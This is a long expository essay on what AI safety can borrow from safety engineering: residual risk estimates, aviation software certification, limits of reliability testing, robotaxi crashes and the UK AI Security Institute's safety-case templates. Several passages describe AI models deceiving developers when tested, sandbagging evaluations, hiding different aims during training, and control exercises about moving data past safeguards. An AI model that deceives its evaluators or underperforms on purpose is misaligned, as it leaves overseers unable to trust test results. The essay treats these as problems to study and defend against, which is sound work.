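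AI developers sometimes test a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it does, they have found an evident failure. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, it may learn to recognise the tests or to deceive more skilfully, which would hide the failure. Refinery inspectors do not have this problem with valves, because testing a valve does not make it work only during inspections.

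The engineer also wants AI companies to state their residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Managers in other industries normally see the risk if nobody acts, the proposed measures, and the risk that would be left, so they can judge what the measures are worth. The engineer roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5 per cent, a combined reduction by a factor of 1,000 would still leave about 50 chances in a million, well above Compton's three.

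In December 2025 the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything close to a concrete estimate of residual risk. Anthropic had taken a step towards one that October, when it judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not completely negligible. An engineer would also want a probability, the period it covers and a range of uncertainty. Without those, nobody can compare the risk with a limit or tell how much a new safeguard has reduced it.

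The engineer's own argument suggests that companies would struggle to produce such an estimate. Safety engineers usually have years of data and detailed knowledge of their plants; AI companies have benchmarks instead. The engineer writes that "traditional risk assessment methods mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people. The essay uses the profession's concepts as aids to intuition. Its case that companies should explain the risk they are taking is stronger than its case that anyone can calculate that risk.

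### Whether the numbers inform or mislead

Nancy Leveson has long objected to probabilistic risk assessment for systems that depend heavily on software and human decisions. Pumps have failure rates because they wear out, but a mistake in a program's requirements has no such rate, since the program will do the wrong thing whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Analysts may therefore calculate a precise probability for the mechanical failures and leave out the design errors and management decisions that matter more.

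She also objects to assuming that failures are independent. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, illustrates the problem. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it and water sprays to contain it. A calculation that treated these safeguards as independent would have made their simultaneous failure seem almost impossible. But cost-cutting and poor maintenance had weakened several of them together. Managers had shut down the refrigeration, workers had disconnected the flare tower for repairs, the scrubber was on standby, and the sprays could not reach high enough.

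Nuclear engineers can partly address this by including common causes in their calculations, as in the example of the three safeguards. That works only for causes they have thought of, and they can't easily assign a probability to a future manager's decision to save money.

Murray and colleagues defend numbers on other grounds. An expert's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals do not change, the modellers know to look for a mistake. Experts who give numbers can also see exactly where they disagree. To test whether a reviewer would catch bad estimates, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with a long record of attacks.

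The defence works better for large predicted changes than for small ones. A tenfold rise from $500 billion would be hard to miss, but a doubling would still fall within the range of estimates for cybercrime without AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a deeper problem with catastrophes, which is that modellers can validate a risk model only by comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to prevent. They suggest using several models and giving more weight to agreement about which safeguards help most than to agreement about total damage. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s ranking of hazards similarly proved more useful than its estimate of how often a core would melt.

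Probability estimates can be useful even without an accident record. Rasmussen's team had very few reactor accidents to study, but it had records of how often valves stuck and generators failed to start. An AI developer can collect similar evidence about its safeguards by testing how often they fail, separately and together. But for the extinction risk that most concerns the refinery engineer, the probabilities on nearly every branch of the tree would depend on opinion.

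## Approving neural networks in aircraft and driverless cars

Neural networks already drive cars on public streets, and manufacturers want to put them in cockpits, so regulators have had to decide what evidence to accept that they are safe. Aviation authorities started from a strict software standard that neural networks do not fit. Road authorities in the United States had no comparable standard and learned much of what they know from two serious crashes.

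### Tracing software to its requirements

The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet more objectives at the higher levels. They have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link each piece of code back to a requirement.

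An autopilot might have a requirement to climb when it is on and the aircraft is below the selected altitude. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements like this to the code to find any that nobody implemented, and follow them back to find code that nobody asked for, which might do something dangerous in flight.

Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If some code never runs, a test may be missing, a requirement may be incomplete, or the software may contain a function nobody intended. At Level A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The climb rule needs three tests for this: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

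*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why neither check works on a neural network. The code of a typical network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this many times. Almost all of the code runs on every input, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Replacing every weight with a random number would ruin the network but leave the coverage unchanged. Engineers cannot trace the weights to requirements either, because training sets them all together and no particular weight is responsible for, say, recognising a runway at dusk.

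DO-178C allows developers to keep some of a program's settings in a separate data file, but they must then verify all the behaviour the file produces. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. They suggest instead treating the trained network as a detailed requirement, which programmers then implement as ordinary arithmetic. The objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects, so a network can meet every objective at that level. This is a reasonable way to approve minor functions, but it works because the standard requires little of them. It does not make the network easier to understand.

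Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, has tried the Level D route with the FAA. Its network recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins described the network's design, training data and intended operating conditions, and supplied test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement is a limited precedent for a network that controls an aircraft, because the pilot can ignore this network's recommendation.

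### Determinism and predictability

*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel where Kyle Ford of Collins said that engineers freeze a neural network after training it, so that its behaviour is "same input, same output every time". The panel's moderator, Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA, said the challenge was to prove predictability. People often attribute the difficulty of approving AI instead to its being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page for the European half of the committee writing a standard for AI in aviation, describes AI systems as non-deterministic.

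Ford and Ryan were describing different properties. A frozen network that detects runways gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image, but in flight it almost never receives the same image twice. Engineers need to know how it will respond to the next image, in slightly different rain or light. They cannot work this out by reading the network's rules, because it contains no readable ones, and nobody can write a complete specification of which patterns of pixels are runways. The network may therefore make the same mistake every time certain conditions occur, and engineers may not learn of it until the aircraft meets those conditions.

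A random process can also be predictable in the way that matters, which is over many trials. A casino can't know how the next roll of a fair die will land, but it can predict its income over a year. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A developer could turn this randomness off and get the same answer to the same question every time, but that wouldn't show how the chatbot will answer a new question.

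Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, say that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, because they are statistically consistent with its training data. This is a fair point, but it gives assurance only for flight conditions that the training data represent.

### How much testing would be enough

If engineers cannot predict a system's failures from its design, they can try to measure how often it fails. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate that would have given such a clean record only a 5 per cent chance:

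e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

After 300 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below about one in 100 hours. To claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would still need 342 years, or longer if a failure occurred.

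At NASA, Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy of the system under test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

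Butler and Finelli also considered ways to shorten the test. As programmers fix bugs, the ones that remain usually cause failures less often, so engineers can try to predict the final failure rate from the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

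Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. A system with one input a month might need 16 days of testing, but flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also could not justify multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because two programs may share a mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by calculating how well failure-free operation predicts future reliability. Suppose an engineer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To reduce the chance of failure in the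 next hour to one in a billion, the engineer would need about a billion failure-free hours.

An engineer who understood the design could reasonably start with more confidence, but most of that confidence would come from the design and only a little from the tests. Even detailed analyses can mislead. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

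### Billions of chatbot queries

A disaster rate per chatbot query is not comparable to a rate per flight hour. A popular chatbot can answer billions of queries in a short time, so its developer can collect a volume of data that aircraft makers lack. By the same formula, 3 billion queries without a disaster would put the rate below one in a billion queries. But at a billion queries a day, that rate would still allow a disaster every day on average.

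The formula also assumes that future queries will be like past ones. Suppose that 1 query in 10 million is a request for help controlling industrial equipment. The 3 billion past queries would include about 300 of these, so the clean record would show only that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 1 in 100 of them. If a factory then connected the chatbot to its machines and 1 query in 1,000 was of this kind, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would rise from one in a billion to one in 100,000, even though the model had not changed.

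In practice, the model usually changes. Developers release new versions, add tools and allow models to work for longer without supervision. Attackers look for requests that are rare in ordinary use. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers have to decide whether each output is correct. A developer may never learn that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, so the record may show fewer failures than occurred.

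In 1996, the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket showed the danger of relying on past use. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster. A number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

### Limiting what the network has to do

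One response is to restrict a learned system to specified operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. A runway detector might be approved only for particular airports, in daylight and good visibility. This gives testers fewer conditions to cover, but something has to detect when the aircraft leaves them, because a network trained on clear images may still give a confident answer in fog.

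European regulators have also developed "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on development to the training of neural networks. Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the network meets its requirements, and that it works on inputs it has not seen before. They record where the training data came from, check the labels, and look for weather, lighting or locations that the data doesn't cover. They test the network on separate data and estimate how much worse it could perform in operation. They also confirm that it behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware as on the computers used for training.

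According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft international standard puts too much emphasis on this process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants evidence about the network's expected error, how confident engineers can be in that figure, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a bad network. But all of these measurements depend on data, so it also has to examine how the developer collected the data.

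A third approach is to add a guard, the simple checking component that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, told the panel that Joby uses machine learning for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Other hardware and software must detect a fault in these functions, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. This works if the fault is detectable. If the network misses an obstacle, the guard needs another way to detect it, preferably a sensor that will not fail for the same reason.

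Pilots can also act as guards, as they do for the Collins altitude recommendation. But EASA (2026) warned a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs time to notice a problem, enough information to understand it, and a realistic way to take over.

### Proving what the ACAS Xu networks would do

For one small group of networks, researchers have used mathematics to avoid the limits of testing. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, recommends either no turn or a gentle or sharp turn left or right. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in tables of about two gigabytes, which is large for some aircraft computers. Other researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in a few megabytes.

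In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tested a program called Reluplex on these networks. Each network has 300 artificial neurons, and each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero. If each neuron's state were fixed, the program could check the network as a set of linear equations. But there are 2^300 possible combinations of states, too many to try. Reluplex leaves most neurons undecided and splits a neuron's two states into separate cases only when necessary. It can then prove that no input in a given range breaks a rule, or find one that does.

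Reluplex proved that networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. The proof covers every input in those ranges, which no number of tests could do. Reluplex also found that a network broke another rule. When the two aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it recommended something else.

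The ACAS Xu networks are unusually suitable for this method because they have only five numerical inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and engineers can write exact rules about those numbers. Nobody has an equally exact formula for "a pedestrian is in this image" or "this medical advice is safe", so a faster proof program would not solve the whole problem for cameras and chatbots. The proofs also cover only what the networks recommend, so engineers have to show separately that following the recommendations avoids collisions.

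In 2021, a group that included engineers from Airbus and Thales proposed combining an ACAS Xu network with parts of the original tables. The system would use the tables wherever engineers could not show that the network's advice was acceptable. This keeps much of the memory saving and provides a well-understood safeguard, but it depends on already having the correct answers, and most developers use machine learning because they don't have them.

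### Aviation rules in late 2026

The joint standard for machine learning in aviation is not finished. The American body SAE International will issue it as ARP6983, and EUROCAE will issue it as ED-324. EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025. The August 2025 slides *ARP6983 / ED-324*, from SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target of June 2026. The EUROCAE working group's page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

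The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, where a failure can be no worse than "major", according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The committee has not agreed on what to require at Levels A and B. EASA has also said it will at first accept only learned components below Level B that developers have trained on labelled examples before installation. The first edition and EASA's initial policy therefore both exclude networks whose failure could crash an aircraft.

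EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on systems with more autonomy, including some that operate with nobody present, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

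The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours simple, low-risk functions and networks that do not change after installation, and manufacturers negotiate the evidence for each new use. This approach let Collins proceed without waiting for the joint standard. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may have to satisfy European and US regulators separately, and the cost could keep some useful systems out of aircraft.

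### Uber's crash in Tempe

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. When Uber and Cruise were testing their driving software, those standards did not assess how well such software drove. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

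The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber had added a pause to prevent unnecessary emergency stops.

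Uber had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system to stop it interfering with Uber's own software. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the collision, the system avoided it in 17. With the system off, the employee was the last safeguard, but was watching a video on a phone. Uber had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one several months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings that would have shown whether they were watching the road.

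The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed, and traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no safety plan. After the crash, it hired former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart as an adviser, and Nat Beuse, who had worked on automated vehicles at the federal road safety agency, to lead its safety work.

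Uber put a second employee back in each car, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also set up a safety management system of the kind airlines use, in which staff report hazards and managers have to follow them up. In 2019 it published a framework for a safety case. These changes addressed what the NTSB had found, but Uber sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, less than three years after the crash, so it did little later driving by which to judge them.

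### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had lost track of the woman and misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. That is usually sensible, but Cruise's engineers had not ensured that the car would stay still if a person might be underneath it.

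The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its dealings with the authorities, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but didn't mention the dragging, even when a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and in February 2024 it appointed Steve Kenner, who had led safety work at other self-driving companies, as its first chief safety officer. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

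Both crashes support Bloomfield and Rushby's view that requirements and hazard analysis are the weak points. Uber's designers had not planned for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and Cruise's had not planned adequately for one trapped under the car. But Uber's perception software also contributed, since it might have predicted Herzberg's path in time if it had classified her consistently. Hiring safety engineers earlier could have helped with both problems, provided they had the authority to delay testing.

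### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The safety standards organisation UL published it in April 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work. A company that follows it must write a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, learned software, maintenance and interactions with people outside it.

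The UL 4600 standard contains long lists of questions to stop engineers from overlooking hazards. They have to consider each hazard, such as unusual pedestrians, or explain why it does not apply to their vehicle. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. UL 4600 does not specify a maximum crash rate or a particular driving test, so a company can follow the procedure while setting a weak safety target.

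Companies also have to monitor whether the assumptions in their safety cases remain true, using safety performance indicators such as how often a car fails to detect a pedestrian in time. This lets a company discover that its argument is wrong before anyone is hurt. In December 2025, Waymo, an American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Texas, a problem that would not have appeared in crash rates until a car hit a child.

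### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo's cars have driven far enough on public roads for their crash statistics to be useful. The company's figures to September 2025 cover 127 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Compared with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same areas, its cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury and about 90 per cent fewer that caused a serious one. Waymo calculated the comparison itself, but companies have to report serious crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check many of the crashes. The differences are large enough that moderate errors in the estimate for human drivers would not eliminate them.

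Deaths are harder to compare because they are much rarer. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, or about 1.6 in 127 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a death. The research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

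The result would also depend on which deaths researchers counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Counting that death would make sense when comparing all the crashes each kind of car is involved in, but less sense when comparing how often each kind of driver causes a death.

A large robotaxi fleet can reach RAND's mileage, but no airliner type has come close to 3 billion flight hours. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about one per 2.6 million hours, nearly 400 times the rate aviation rules permit for a single type of catastrophic failure. Crash data can therefore show whether a driverless car is safer than human drivers in the conditions where it has driven, but not whether its software meets the standard for aircraft.

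The figures also provide less evidence about new conditions. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, after the period the figures cover. Freeway driving involves fewer pedestrians and junctions but much higher speeds, so Waymo needs separate evidence for it. The company also updates its software regularly, and after each update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence of safety.

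## Safety cases at the UK AI Security Institute and the engineers' objections

Driverless car companies that follow UL 4600 write a safety case, the kind of document that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. In 2024 the UK's AISI began to research how a developer could write one for a frontier model. Safety engineers have been among the closest critics of this research. They disagree with AISI's researchers about what a safety case is for, and have long disagreed among themselves about whether safety cases work.

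### From reactors to AI models

Regulators of hazardous industries traditionally wrote design rules and checked that companies followed them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in this approach, because it did not push companies to examine thoroughly how their own plants might fail. In a safety case, the company has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and the regulator then looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

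Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended them, and regulations made in 1992 required operators to write them. Defence, rail and healthcare organisations also use safety cases, as do the people responsible for high-rise blocks of flats.

Safety cases came into machine learning through work on driverless vehicles. In 2021 Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf and three colleagues published safety case templates for autonomous systems, which later influenced AISI's work.

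In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could use:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but will reliably not do so.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

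The inability argument is the simplest, but it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. The deference argument is for systems so advanced that people can no longer judge them without help.

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, focused on how a company would use a safety case. The developer would write it before a major decision, an independent reviewer would look for flaws in it, and the board or a regulator would then decide. All of them would assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinced them otherwise. The document would have to state its objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, including the conditions under which it expires.

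In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than an agreed margin, such as a year's expected progress from better prompts and tools. They gave these figures to show what a precise case would look like, and did not claim that anyone could yet demonstrate that a model met them.

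### A fragment of a safety case

In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a worked example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence or smaller claims are enough to support a larger claim.

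One branch of their template runs roughly as follows:

| Claim | Argument linking it to the claim above |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | (start of the branch) |
| It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks | Every attack is either conventional or novel, and another branch covers novel ones |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | Developers can list the combinations of attacker, method and target, and test the easiest |
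| It does not raise the non-expert to an apprentice's score on a set of hacking exercises | The exercises are a good substitute for real attacks |
| It stayed below that score in every test | The tests brought out the model's full ability |

The exercises are "capture the flag" problems, in which testers hide a string of text in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. They are easy to mark because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The evidence at the bottom of the branch consists of the results and independent reviews of how the testers obtained them.

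Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column. Hacking exercises might not resemble attacks on a power station. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises that the model fails. The testers might use poor prompts or too few tools, or the model might deliberately underperform, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues recorded such doubts in the template as "defeaters". They suggested, for example, that further training on successful solutions could reveal abilities a model was hiding, but they left several doubts for a full safety case to resolve.

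Testing only the easiest attacks is also less safe than it looks. It assumes that a model unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones, but models may not find the same things difficult as people do. A model could be worse than an apprentice at operating an unfamiliar tool and much better at searching a million lines of code for a flaw.

Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical limit on risk because they thought a number would imply more rigour than the tests could provide. However, two of them had also worked on the paper with the 1-in-10-million illustration. Leaving out a number is reasonable, but it means the claim at the top of the table depends on the word "unacceptable", which somebody else has to define.

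*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AISI post that introduced the template, called it good enough for systems of low capability and said that confidence should fall as test results approached the danger level. That has since happened in cybersecurity, where by May 2026 AISI had tested two models that could complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A developer of such a model would have to base its safety case mainly on safeguards. AISI also found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured ability, so the doubt about whether tests bring out a model's full ability was justified.

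### What AISI built and where the work stands

Full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible in August 2024, so AISI planned to write "sketches", detailed guesses about the arguments and evidence that a particular safety method would need. It hoped to find the gaps before anyone had to rely on a real case. Its partners included two frontier developers, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

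Several sketches followed. AISI's researchers and Redwood wrote the sketch on AI control that Simon Mylius later used for his STPA study. Its main evidence would come from an exercise in which one team plays the AI agent and tries to get confidential data past another team's safeguards. Other work covered safeguards against misuse, and training by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. None of these was a finished case for a released model.

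The institute's alignment researchers also use safety cases to plan research. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained that the researchers break a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time. For instance, if the argument for debate needs a mathematical result that nobody has proved, the sketch shows who should work on it and why it matters. A safety case used this way can be useful even if nobody completes it.

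AISI has published no blog post under the heading "Safety Cases" since 10 February 2025. Most of its later posts concern evaluations, red-teaming and ways to monitor or restrain models, and by February 2026 it and its partners had assembled £27 million for outside alignment research. The safety case programme seems to have spread into other teams rather than stopped. The example case for misuse safeguards appeared under red-teaming in May 2025, and the job advertisement from early 2026 still listed safety cases as relevant experience. Companies have meanwhile taken up the idea, most notably OpenAI, which now plans safety cases for training runs.

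### The York critique

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York published the most detailed criticism of this work. They reviewed papers by AISI, AI companies and others, and concluded that the writers had borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case but left out much of the practice.

The York researchers' main complaint is that the safety cases in the AI papers start too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests such as checking the effect of a bird strike are one step among many. In the AI papers, a developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and, if it finds none, argues that the model is safe. The researchers want the case to begin before training, cover choices such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the system.

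Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the work into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They read *Safety Cases*, a 2025 AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite is more likely, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people running it.

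A second complaint is about the cyber template's branch on novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about those attacks with three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new threats, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. They give no argument that this evidence is enough, and Feakins and colleagues say that this misses a central purpose of the notation.

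They are right that this branch lacks an argument. The three measures show that a developer could respond to a novel attack, but the attack might do its damage first. An argument would need a testable claim such as "we can notice and stop a new kind of attack before it causes serious harm". Goemans and colleagues recorded almost exactly this doubt as a defeater, along with the worry that a company would hesitate to withdraw a profitable model. But the rest of the template has an argument at nearly every level, so one faulty branch is weak evidence that AI researchers generally attach evidence without argument.

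The York researchers' third objection is that the AI papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. If the AI version drops the techniques those industries use, the industries' record no longer supports it. This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases must work for AI because they work for reactors. It does not answer the other reasons Buhl and colleagues gave for using safety cases. One of these is that outsiders find it easier to criticise an explicit argument, which does not depend on the record of other industries.

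The AI researchers departed from the engineers more clearly in what their papers cover than in how they set out an argument. The notation in the cyber template came partly from Bloomfield's work, and Goemans and colleagues thanked him, among others, for feedback. They also suggest STPA in the template as one way to check whether a developer has overlooked an important kind of risk.

### York's alternative and AISI's best answer

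Feakins and colleagues drew up a short safety case of their own in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format common in British defence. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They examine two ways it might do so, by helping someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and by behaving well in training while hiding different aims. For each, they list measures during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every measure.

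They describe a series of remedies for the weapons risk. A developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse certain requests. Some requests will still get through, so it adds further training or guardrails. The person who owns the risk then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. The record lists the measures the developer took and any it knowingly left out.

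This is a better account of a company's responsibilities than a set of test scores. It is limited as a demonstration because the evidence comes from published research on various models, not from one system that the York researchers examined. It also leaves the hardest question open, as AISI did, because a developer can describe every measure it took against hidden aims without knowing whether they worked.

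AISI's researchers had already published much of what they could say in reply. They called the cyber template a proof of concept and said a full case would also cover the company's safety culture and staff training. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, published by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in February 2025, described a case that evolves throughout development, so that engineers could consult it when deciding, for example, whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with bank theft.

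Their strongest answer would be that AI developers usually can't predict the effects of their design choices. An engine designer who makes a part thicker can calculate how much stronger it will be. A developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model and test it to learn the effect. Until such effects are predictable, a record of design choices can show that a company was careful but not that its model is safe, and much of the evidence has to come from tests on the finished system.

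That answers the comparison with aircraft engines, but it doesn't justify leaving development out. Developers can test design choices too, and AISI has since done so. In October 2026 it reported that removing certain data before training was an effective safeguard for openly released protein models, though further training might undo it. York wanted this kind of evidence, and a developer has to plan for it before training starts.

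### Boundaries, tolerable risk and missing theory

Bloomfield and Rushby presented their own criticism at an AISI conference in Berkeley in November 2024. They support safety cases for AI but think that developers and governments have defined the system too narrowly. An analyst who considers only the algorithm will miss, for example, uses of the product that its makers never intended.

They also think the range of harms is too narrow. The commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrated on catastrophes caused by malicious users of very capable future systems. Bloomfield and Rushby coined the term "Artificial Fairly Good Intelligence" for systems that could do lasting damage without any malicious user. Such systems might be just good enough to replace workers, or might fill the internet with mediocre information until people trust institutions less. These harms are serious,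 but they result from the combined effects of many companies' products, so a safety case for one model is a poor place to deal with them.

Tolerable risk also remains undefined. Somebody has to decide how to compare many small harms, such as distress caused by chatbots, with a small chance of a chemical plant poisoning its neighbours. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the required confidence depends on the decision as well as the system, including how much harm could happen before anyone noticed a mistake and whether they could reverse the decision. Releasing a model openly needs a stronger case than running it on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw a model it runs itself but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

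Their most technical criticism concerns the step from "something measured to something useful". For aircraft software, an established theory of testing connects a measurement, coverage, with something useful, such as knowing that the program contains no code that can never run. AI developers want to know that a model will not help anyone disable a water supply. They can measure that it failed 50 hacking exercises, but they have no comparable theory for judging how far that result supports the conclusion they want.

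### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

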